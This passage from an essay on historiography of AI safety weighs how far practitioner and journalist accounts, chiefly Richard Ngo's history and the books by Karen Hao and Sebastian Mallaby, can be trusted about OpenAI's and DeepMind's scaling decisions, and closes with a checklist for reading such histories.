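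Amodei's remark is better evidence than Irving's of how people reasoned at the time, because he made it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, whereas Irving was looking back after the race had begun. But it shows only what Amodei was willing to tell a reporter. Other accounts of the same work emphasize other reasons. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that the team which later founded the company led the training of GPT-3, "justified in part" by its work on scaling laws. In a16z's *Improving AI*, an interview with a venture capital firm, Amodei says that GPT-2 convinced him because it could pick up translation from five examples. These accounts explain why he expected scaling to work, but he could also have wanted it for safety.

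| | Hao, *Empire of AI* | Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | OpenAI and Altman | DeepMind and Hassabis |
| Access to that subject | A visit in 2019, then mostly refusals | More than thirty hours of conversation |
| Safety reasons for scaling at OpenAI | Models that could discuss human values; a lead over competitors | Models that could follow instructions |
| Who gave the reasons | Amodei, partly in 2019 | Irving, looking back |
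| What turned DeepMind towards language models | Mainly GPT-3 | Mainly Irving's arrival |

The last row shows a real disagreement. Mallaby and Hao both report that Irving, who joined DeepMind in October 2019, brought from OpenAI an argument for relying on language alone. Mallaby writes that his arrival "tipped the balance", while Hao writes that GPT-3 convinced the laboratory to commit more resources the following year. Mallaby had interviewed Irving, and people tend to remember their own part in an event best. But Irving's memo may also have prepared his colleagues to take GPT-3 seriously.

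### From a participant to a book and back

In *What just happened?*, Ngo says that alignment researchers' role in advancing AI is apparent "even to outsiders who investigate the field", and names Mallaby and Hao. He quotes Amodei's remark about human values from Hao's book and Irving's remark about stronger models from Mallaby's. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, after GPT-3, so he needed other people's accounts of these decisions. But Hao and Mallaby, the outsiders he cites, got the two remarks from researchers inside OpenAI. Amodei made his remark to Hao in 2019, she published it in 2025, and Ngo quoted it in 2026 in a history of the community to which he and Amodei had both belonged.

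Ngo considers it very notable that both authors noticed safety arguments backfiring, but he says in a footnote that they make the point in ways that are "only partly true". Besides Mallaby's mistake about Christiano, he objects to Hao's claim that huge language models could have come only from OpenAI. He thinks she underestimates Moore's law, the long-running trend for computer chips to become more powerful, which would have made such models affordable to others. He also says she often seems to be trying to "score points" against the technology industry.

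Hao adds independent evidence on that point. She reports that GPT-3 led Jeff Dean, then Google's research head, to urge colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model. Researchers at Meta asked their leaders for similar resources. Google and Meta executives held back until ChatGPT appeared. None of this depends on what OpenAI's safety researchers remember about themselves, so Ngo can fairly cite it to support his claim about the effects of their work. Hao's book gives him much less independent support on their motives.

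The Effective Altruism Forum post relies on Hao even more heavily. Its author had thought of Amodei as a safety researcher for years and was surprised to learn from a journalist how large a part he had played in scaling up GPT. The post stresses that Hao's book is "fact-checked", but a fact-checker can confirm that Amodei said something in 2019, not that he was giving his real reasons.

A claim about Hassabis's motives has spread in a similar way. He told Mallaby that he wasn't interested in power for its own sake. Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power", and the Council on Foreign Relations quotes that line in its announcement of *The Infinity Machine*. Penguin adds on its page for the book that this makes him unlike his rivals. A reader could find the claim in several places with no source for it except Hassabis. The Wire is more sceptical,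 and contrasts his remark with the way he removed Suleyman from the company they had co-founded.

### Counting the witnesses

Suppose participants' accounts of their reasons are wrong one time in five. Two participants who err independently will both be wrong only one time in 25, but two books that rely on the same participant will both be wrong one time in five, however carefully they are written. Readers often can't tell whether two books share a source, because journalists promise some sources anonymity. Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, *The Optimist*, came out at about the same time as Hao's, and the encyclopedia entry "Empire of AI" says the two books rely on similar sources.

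Hao's quotation from Amodei and Mallaby's from Irving fall between these cases. Amodei and Irving are separate sources, but they worked together on safety at OpenAI, and Ngo understands that Irving supported Amodei's plan. Colleagues who agreed on a justification at the time will probably remember the same one. Both also look better if they wanted larger models for the sake of safety. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of how the team justified the plan to itself, but weaker evidence of its actual motives.

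The journalists' shared conclusion that the plan backfired may not be independent either. Critics within AI safety had said the same soon after ChatGPT appeared, and Hao and Mallaby both interviewed people close to those arguments. They may have heard the conclusion from those people or reached it themselves, since the race was obvious by then.

Records from the time and testimony under cross-examination are better checks than another book. In an interview reposted on the blog Prophecy Update (2026), Hao said it was good to see much of what she had discovered come out at a trial that year, and the interviewer reported that Hao felt vindicated. A trial can force companies to produce documents, and opposing lawyers can challenge a witness's story. But if a former employee who had already talked to Hao repeated the same story in court, that testimony would not be independent confirmation.

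### What outsiders want from the past

Hao and Mallaby have no AI safety research programme to defend and don't need the field's leading figures to hire them, so they lack some of the interests that affect Ngo's and Christiano's retrospectives. But they have purposes of their own, as their treatment of inevitability shows.

Hao calls OpenAI's actions "the opposite of inevitable". Her evidence is that no other company spent on OpenAI's scale until ChatGPT had shown that such spending could pay off. This supports the claim that OpenAI brought the boom forward, but not that nobody else would have started one. If Hao is right, people chose the present course of AI and could choose another. She ends her book by recommending smaller models for specific tasks and fair wages for data workers. Deck uses her history to take a side in the dispute over what AI safety is, concluding from it that people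 should stop discussing safety in terms of hypothetical dangers.

Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post that calls his book "a very good history of DeepMind". If it was, it is easier to forgive Hassabis for joining it. The reviewer isn't convinced, because much of Mallaby's evidence suggests that Altman and Elon Musk started the race for reasons that had little to do with China. The reviewer also can't tell whether one sentence about competition with China is Mallaby's opinion or Hassabis's, a common difficulty with biographies based on long interviews. The book has given Mallaby a platform on policy. In Executive Functions' *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, he discusses relations with China and growing government control of AI companies.

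Hao and Mallaby's agreement about OpenAI is weaker evidence than their different attitudes to the industry might suggest, because their interests on this matter are much alike. Hao, who is hostile to the industry, wrote an indictment of OpenAI, and Mallaby admires his protagonist, who runs one of OpenAI's main rivals. The best support for the narrower claim that Amodei's group led the scaling is Anthropic's own account, though it presents this as an achievement.

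## Whether a history that serves the present can be trusted

Richard Ngo's history of AI safety supports agent foundations, Burden and colleagues' chapter helps to recruit students, and OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2 helped to justify releasing models regularly. A history can serve a purpose and still be true, so these purposes aren't reason enough to reject all three. Readers still need a way to decide which parts to believe.

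### The sceptical argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The author gains if readers believe the story.
2. The prospect of gain biases what the author puts in.
3. Readers cannot see what the author left out.
4. Therefore the history is unreliable.

Authors usually gain something from their histories, but seldom from every claim in them. Ngo gains if more people take up agent foundations, but it makes no difference to him whether DeepMind began its first large language model in 2020 or 2021. It is also hard to tell whether he gains overall. In the comments on the second instalment of *What just happened?*, one reader suggested that Ngo's contrarian opinions had won him more respect than he had at OpenAI, so he might be following incentives too. Another pointed out that people listen to him partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Ngo agreed that this should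 make readers more sceptical of him. But he also criticises many of the people who fund and employ alignment researchers, which may not help his career.

Things other than the prospect of gain can also bias what a historian includes, and some of them matter more. Ngo says he centres his story on Paul Christiano because Christiano explained his reasoning in public. Dario Amodei was just as important to the new approach but published little about his views. Carl Shulman, an early researcher at MIRI, seems to have had similar ideas but didn't set them out until much later. Ngo thanks Christiano for leaving enough of a record to criticise. Christiano gets most of the blame because he explained himself most, which could happen without anyone intending it.

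How easily readers can tell what an author left out depends on the field. Few of Edwin Boring's American students would have checked his portrait of Wilhelm Wundt against Wundt's ten German volumes on the psychology of peoples. Readers of Ngo can open most of the posts he discusses and see their dates and original comments, but they can't see private material, such as internal memos, conversations and decisions not to start a project.

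Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the history is probably incomplete in a way that suits its author. Every sentence in an incomplete history can still be true. Readers might be able to trust its dates but not its account of which events mattered.

### Arguments and testimony

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Ngo's argument that safety researchers can't use overhangs to justify relieving every bottleneck, for example, doesn't depend on its source, because anyone can follow it without knowing who made it. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and disagreed with much of Ngo's post, had no interest in helping Ngo's case, but he replied that the overhang arguments did look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

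Testimony is different because readers have to rely on the person giving it, so Ngo's interests are relevant when he reports what a colleague told him. Suppose a reader thinks a conversation is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose also that the author would report it nine times in ten if it had happened, and one time in ten if it hadn't. After reading the report, the reader should be 90% confident that the conversation happened. If the author badly wants the story to be true and would tell it six times in ten even if it were false, the same report justifies only 60% confidence.

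By contrast, an embarrassing admission is strong evidence for the thing admitted, because authors rarely invent one. To use invented numbers, if an author would confess to something embarrassing three times in ten when it was true and one time in fifty when it was false, a reader who began by thinking it equally likely to be true or false should end up about 94% confident that it is true. This is why Ngo's admission that he once voted down a criticism of OpenAI is more believable than his account of other people's motives. The admission doesn't make the rest of the book or post more believable.

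### What practitioners know

Practitioners have at least three advantages over outsiders: they understand the technical work, they can talk to the people involved, and they remember things that nobody wrote down.

Insiders' memories are especially useful for projects that failed, because they can correct the habit of writing only about what led to the present. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls a secretive group there that his friends nicknamed the "danger team". For a while it was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which artificial agents were supposed to become intelligent partly by hunting and eating one another. He doesn't think anything came of it. A historian working from published papers would probably miss Gaia, and so miss some of the evidence that DeepMind's leaders expected AGI to come from agents in simulated worlds.

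Access to sources can distort a history, because people are talking to an author they know and expect to meet again. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Ngo understands language models very well, but he misread which version of GPT-3 OpenAI had compared with its small InstructGPT model.

Some scientists go further and defend judging the past by present knowledge. The physicist Steven Weinberg did so in 2015, arguing that science makes progress and that a historian who ignores what scientists now know will understand less about what earlier ones were doing. His argument is persuasive for mechanics, because a historian who knows how planets move can more easily see which of an astronomer's difficulties came from bad data and which from a bad theory.

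AI safety has much less settled knowledge to judge by. Researchers now know that deep learning could produce very capable systems, so a historian can fairly say that people who denied this in 2016 were wrong. But researchers don't know how to align a system much more capable than people, so a historian who calls a past alignment proposal a step forward or a dead end is making a forecast. Weinberg's defence therefore applies much better to histories of AI capabilities than to histories of attempts to make AI safe.

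### Why every historian writes from the present

*Presentist History for Pluralist Science* (Chang, 2020) argues that even a professional historian with no stake in the field, whom a sceptic might prefer to wait for, would be writing from the present. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, says that history-writing, like a funeral, is for the living. He accepts that historians try to understand past people on their own terms, but doubts that anyone could do so completely. If a historian managed to think exactly like Aristotle, we would need a second historian to explain what the first was saying.

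The usual reply is that historians can't escape the present but should try. Michael Gordin, who reviewed one of Chang's books, takes this view and thinks the effort is worth making because it is so hard. Chang answers that historians can set aside only some of their present concerns, so they have to choose which ones. That choice depends on the purpose of the history, which he would like them to state.

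He treats Whig history as only one kind of presentism, and thinks even this kind has its uses. A plaque on a chapel in Leeds calls its former minister Joseph Priestley the discoverer of oxygen. Priestley believed in phlogiston and thought he had found "dephlogisticated air", so the plaque misstates his view. But it reminds people who credit only Lavoisier that Priestley made the gas before him and told him about it.

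Chang judges scientists' own histories less harshly than the sceptic does. He thinks they are often "not so wrong", and that their main fault is unoriginality, because scientists remember whatever led to the current orthodoxy. He recommends "loser's history", which recovers good ideas that the winners forgot. Chang has an interest in this conclusion, since it gives professional historians work that scientists won't do for themselves, but the division of labour is still sensible.

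Ngo's history is partly a loser's history, since he wants to recover the early rationalists' way of thinking from a field that moved on. Chang warns that many losers deserved to lose, and that deciding which ones didn't is a judgement made in the present. Ngo has to make that judgement about a programme he works on, whereas Chang writes about phlogiston chemistry without hoping to work in it.

Chang also defends explaining people's actions in terms they would have rejected. For example, historians have explained Galileo's conduct by his search for patronage, and they may be right even if Galileo would have disagreed. Ngo similarly attributes safety researchers' choices to prestige and fear of criticising the powerful. Chang's argument shows that this kind of explanation is legitimate, but it doesn't supply evidence for any particular case.

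### If deep learning had stalled

A thought experiment helps show which sentences in a history depend on how things turned out. In it, every document written before 2020 stays the same, but language models then stop improving as they get larger. Meanwhile, researchers in agent foundations develop a general theory of agents and use it to build a machine that reliably has the goals they intended. The table shows what would probably happen to six claims from today's histories.

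| Claim | Source | If deep learning had stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long document arguing that AI would improve mainly through computing power | Ngo | True, but few historians would mention it |
| In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI | *Timeline of AI safety* | True, but now an example of backing the wrong horse |
| Events have vindicated the idea of prosaic AGI | Ngo | False |
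| "Prosaic AI alignment" is a foundational text | Morgan S | False, or true only of a small school |
| The field matured from speculation into a rigorous discipline | Burden and colleagues | Probably still claimed, with theorists as the heroes |
| Safety researchers favoured arguments that let them do important-seeming work | Ngo | As true or false as before |

Statements about who wrote or paid for what stay true, though a historian might no longer think them worth including. Verdicts change, often rightly, as later events provide new evidence. A historian should take the success of deep learning into account when judging deep learning, but it is much weaker evidence about how well people reasoned beforehand.

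In the passage that Morgan S quotes from Christiano's 2016 post, Christiano called prosaic AGI only "conceivable", and wanted researchers to study it because they wouldn't know how to align it. That was a good reason in 2016 and would have remained one if deep learning had stalled, just as buying fire insurance is sensible even if the house never burns down. When Ngo writes that the prosaic intuition "has been vindicated", he makes the post sound more like a prediction than it was. If deep learning had stalled, historians would have made the post sound like a failed prediction, which would have been equally unfair.

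MIRI would benefit from the same kind of hindsight. Its early papers make it look slow in our world. In the alternative history, the papers would contain the same theorems, but a historian would praise the patience of people who kept working while everyone else pursued bigger models.

Ngo's claim about motives is the most revealing. If safety researchers in 2018 were rationalising a wish to be at the centre of things, they were doing so whether or not their models later became famous. An account of their motives shouldn't depend on that later success, but it probably does. Had language models stalled, the same researchers would look like harmless enthusiasts, and nobody would have searched their old posts for signs of self-deception. Ngo may still be right about them, but he needs evidence from the time, such as an argument that changed whenever it became inconvenient, rather than his view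 of how badly things turned out.

### Four corrections to Ngo's history

Ngo posted his history on a forum with open comments, so readers could challenge it as soon as it appeared. Four of the points they disputed show how this checking works.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Amodei published their paper on scaling laws. Ngo originally cited Amodei as someone unwilling to hold back even a paper that so directly sped up AI. A reader replied that OpenAI had held it back for about six months. Another, citing "a well-placed source", said Amodei had opposed publishing it and asked how Ngo knew otherwise. Ngo answered that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's stance from his role as team leader and senior author. Ngo withdrew the claim and marked the withdrawal in the text.

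This correction is good but incomplete. Earlier in the same post, Ngo still writes that Amodei "released" the paper, and treats this as evidence that Amodei wasn't following a coherent plan. If Amodei opposed publication, that inference is doubtful too. The new evidence was also second-hand, and Ngo suspected the anonymous source of being too kind to Amodei. Nobody in the discussion showed that Amodei had pushed for the paper, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that he tried to stop it.

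Ngo often uses phrases such as "my understanding is" or "I recall" to signal how he knows something. The claim about Amodei's unwillingness had no such signal, although it was an inference.

Sebastian Mallaby named Christiano among those who favoured scaling up OpenAI's language models aggressively. Ngo added a footnote that Christiano "tells me he didn't support" doing this for GPT-2. Christiano has an obvious reason to say so now. But Ngo criticises Christiano more than he criticises anyone else, and a careless or hostile author would have repeated Mallaby's claim without the footnote. It is therefore easy to believe that Christiano told Ngo this, but harder to know whether he remembers correctly.

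In his main text, Ngo goes a little further than saying that Christiano didn't support the strategy. His understanding is that Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI. A message from 2019 could show which is right. Christiano's later view doesn't settle the question. He wrote in 2023 that more investment in agents built from language models would slow progress later, but he could have believed that and still have had doubts about GPT-2 in 2019.

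Ngo's main evidence that RLHF mattered to ChatGPT was that people preferred the small InstructGPT model to one more than 100 times its size. In a footnote, he called Beth Barnes's caution about overfitting plausible but wrote that it "doesn't change my point much".

When a reader asked why not, Ngo explained that a factor of 100 had seemed big enough to still matter if it shrank somewhat, then conceded that overfitting could bring it "a long way down". He kept only the narrower complaint that Christiano should have discussed the result in his own retrospective. Anyone who reads only the post and its footnotes will miss the concession. The post also still makes the more basic mistake of describing the larger model as one trained on good examples.

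Wei Dai objected that Ngo's first instalment discussed how Holden Karnofsky had been wrong about AGI for eight years, but didn't mention that for about as long MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and possibly a single philosopher. He argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded that plan.

Ngo replied that he mostly blamed Karnofsky for making a very similar mistake straight afterwards, and asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai answered that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, that he could find no clear retraction until much later, and that a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 had told him MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited kind of AI, which would carry out one decisive task. The evidence that MIRI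 had the plan in 2013 is good, but the evidence for 2016 consists of the lack of a clear retraction and one person's recollection. Some readers voted to show that they disagreed.

Ngo defended MIRI by arguing that its plan would have failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents rather than spend money on systems nobody understood. He also complained that Dai's comment hardly engaged with his post. But in the second instalment he wrote that MIRI had used doubts about prosaic alignment to justify trying to build AGI itself, and referred readers to Dai's comment for details. Dai had changed the history and found an omission that flattered the author's side, the kind the sceptic says readers can't find.

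### What the comments missed

The comments on Ngo's posts were most useful when the commenter had a specific fact or had witnessed the events. One commenter, who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, confirmed that colleagues had defended WebGPT, the browsing model, as a way to make AI more honest, and remembered telling them that this was a bad argument. This comment gives Ngo's account some support and adds a dissenter he had left out.

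Readers disagreed more about the arguments. One thought Ngo had misdescribed the case for using up an overhang. According to this reader, everyone agreed that faster progress now would bring AGI sooner, and the claim was only that progress would be slower at each level of capability, because less computing power would exist by then. When Ngo asked where he could read the best statement of the argument, the reader knew of nothing better than Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Christiano's scattered posts. The idea had influenced careers for years without a full written defence, so a historian has to reconstruct it from people who may each remember a different version.

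Readers' comments can also add errors. One reader told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky had very much liked the RLHF paper. Ngo was surprised, and thought this might move him towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looked bad only in hindsight. Another reader then explained that Yudkowsky had been praising a later paper, on summarising text, mainly because it measured how its method broke down when pushed too far. Yudkowsky may have liked RLHF too, but his praise for the later paper didn't show that.

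The worst gaps are in what people won't say in public. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff commented that, from 2018, staff guided researchers to dismiss existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and to talk about health and climate instead. Relaxing this guidance reportedly took months of internal argument. The commenter declined to say much more because "my comms training and instincts on risk-aversion run too deep". Open comments include only what people are willing to write, and many potential witnesses in AI safety still work for the companies involved or hope to.

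### Memory and the record in Musk v. Altman

Documents from the time can correct bad memories. Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed the organisation's founding purpose, and the case made many private messages public. Some of these messages are relevant to how OpenAI's founders now describe its origins.

In February 2023 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had named the company "Open" AI because it was meant to be open source, and that it was intended as a non-profit counterweight to Google. Altman's first email to him about the idea, in May 2015, supports the part about Google. Altman wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

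The part about openness is more doubtful. In December 2015, days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay arguing that making powerful AI available to everyone could be dangerous. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind used it to challenge Musk's plan. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, answered the essay in an email to Musk and others. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

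Musk's memory of 2015 was therefore partly right. He may well have wanted OpenAI to publish its work, as it did at first, but within weeks of the launch he had agreed that this wouldn't last. In his first instalment, Ngo treats the goal of making AGI open as nearly the opposite of what the early rationalists wanted, but the exchange shows that at least one founder already shared some of their worry.

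The emails are weaker evidence about motives. Ngo treats Altman's message as a central example of a common mistake, in which people decide that a bad outcome is inevitable and then help bring it about. One commenter thought Altman had made no mistake and had simply seen a chance to gain power. Altman's words fit both readings. He was also writing to a rich man who already feared Google's lead in AI, so he had good reason to mention that lead.

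A private journal may be more trustworthy, since its author isn't trying to persuade anyone. Greg Brockman, another founder, kept one that became evidence in the case. His notes of a 2017 conversation, which are a summary rather than a transcript, record Musk announcing a battle and then saying he doesn't want to pave the road to hell with good intentions. Sutskever says they shouldn't create AGI before making it act in people's best interests. These notes make it hard to argue that the founders talked about safety only for the public, but the same few lines are full of excitement about beating rivals, so it is just as hard to argue that safety was all they cared about.

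Lawyers choose which documents to put before a court, so a lawsuit also produces a selection, but the two sides have opposite interests and each can expose what the other leaves out. Public documents from companies need more care. Given the account of DeepMind's communications rules, a 2018 interview in which one of its researchers dismisses existential risk is weak evidence of what that researcher believed.

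Ngo's history relies on both memory and records. He isn't sure whether he heard Altman make the overhang argument in 2022 or 2023, but he links to a blog post in which Altman also made it, so readers don't have to rely on his memory. The forum's stored votes also reminded him that he had once voted against a critic of OpenAI.

### Seventeen experts on the field's mistakes

Better records would settle many facts, but participants would still disagree about what the facts mean. In 2024 the researcher Euan McLean published interviews in which he asked 17 AI safety experts whether the community had made any big mistakes. The experts included researchers at AI companies, academics and an organiser of protests against AI development. Ngo, then still at OpenAI, was one of them.

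A common complaint in their answers was that the community had relied too much on long theoretical arguments and too little on experiments. Others thought it was too insular, put people off with extreme views, or didn't think independently enough. Some criticised its support for the leading AI companies. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on alignment research, compared this to people worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. Adam Gleave, who runs a non-profit research organisation, thought the community had quite possibly been harmful overall.

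Some of the mistakes that interviewees named were nearly opposites. Some thought the community had neglected policy and public campaigning, while others thought it was a mistake to campaign for a pause in AI development. In his later history, Ngo agrees with the critics of the companies but not with those who wanted less theory, because he thinks the field gave up on theory too soon. Someone who read only his history might not realise that many of his colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same years.

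One interviewer chose all seventeen people, so the interviews can't show how common each opinion is, and asking about mistakes naturally leads people to name some. But the interviews are good evidence against any history that presents its verdict as what the field has learned. They also predate Ngo's history by two years, so the interviewees weren't responding to it.

### How to read a practitioner history

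It would take months to check a whole history, but its recommendation usually depends on a few sentences. A reader can find those and do the following:

1. **Look up the author.** Find out where they worked during the events, where they work now and what they want readers to do.
2. **Sort the sentences.** Separate what people did from why they did it, and both from whether it was a good idea.
3. **Ask how the author knows.** They may have been present, heard it from someone or worked it out. Treat an inference as an inference even when the author states it flatly.
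4. **Find a record from the time.** Check who wrote it and whom they were trying to persuade.
5. **Change the ending.** Imagine that the losing approach had won. If the author's account of people's motives would change too, look for evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome.
6. **Read the corrections.** Look in the comments and footnotes, then check whether the author also revised the conclusions that relied on the mistake.
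7. **Read somebody the author criticises.** Note which events both of them accept, and rely on those first.

For Ngo's history, the last step is to read Christiano's retrospective on RLHF. Ngo and Christiano agree that Christiano helped develop the method, that OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT changed public opinion about AI. They disagree about how much RLHF contributed to that change, and a reader should trust neither on that point without an experiment.
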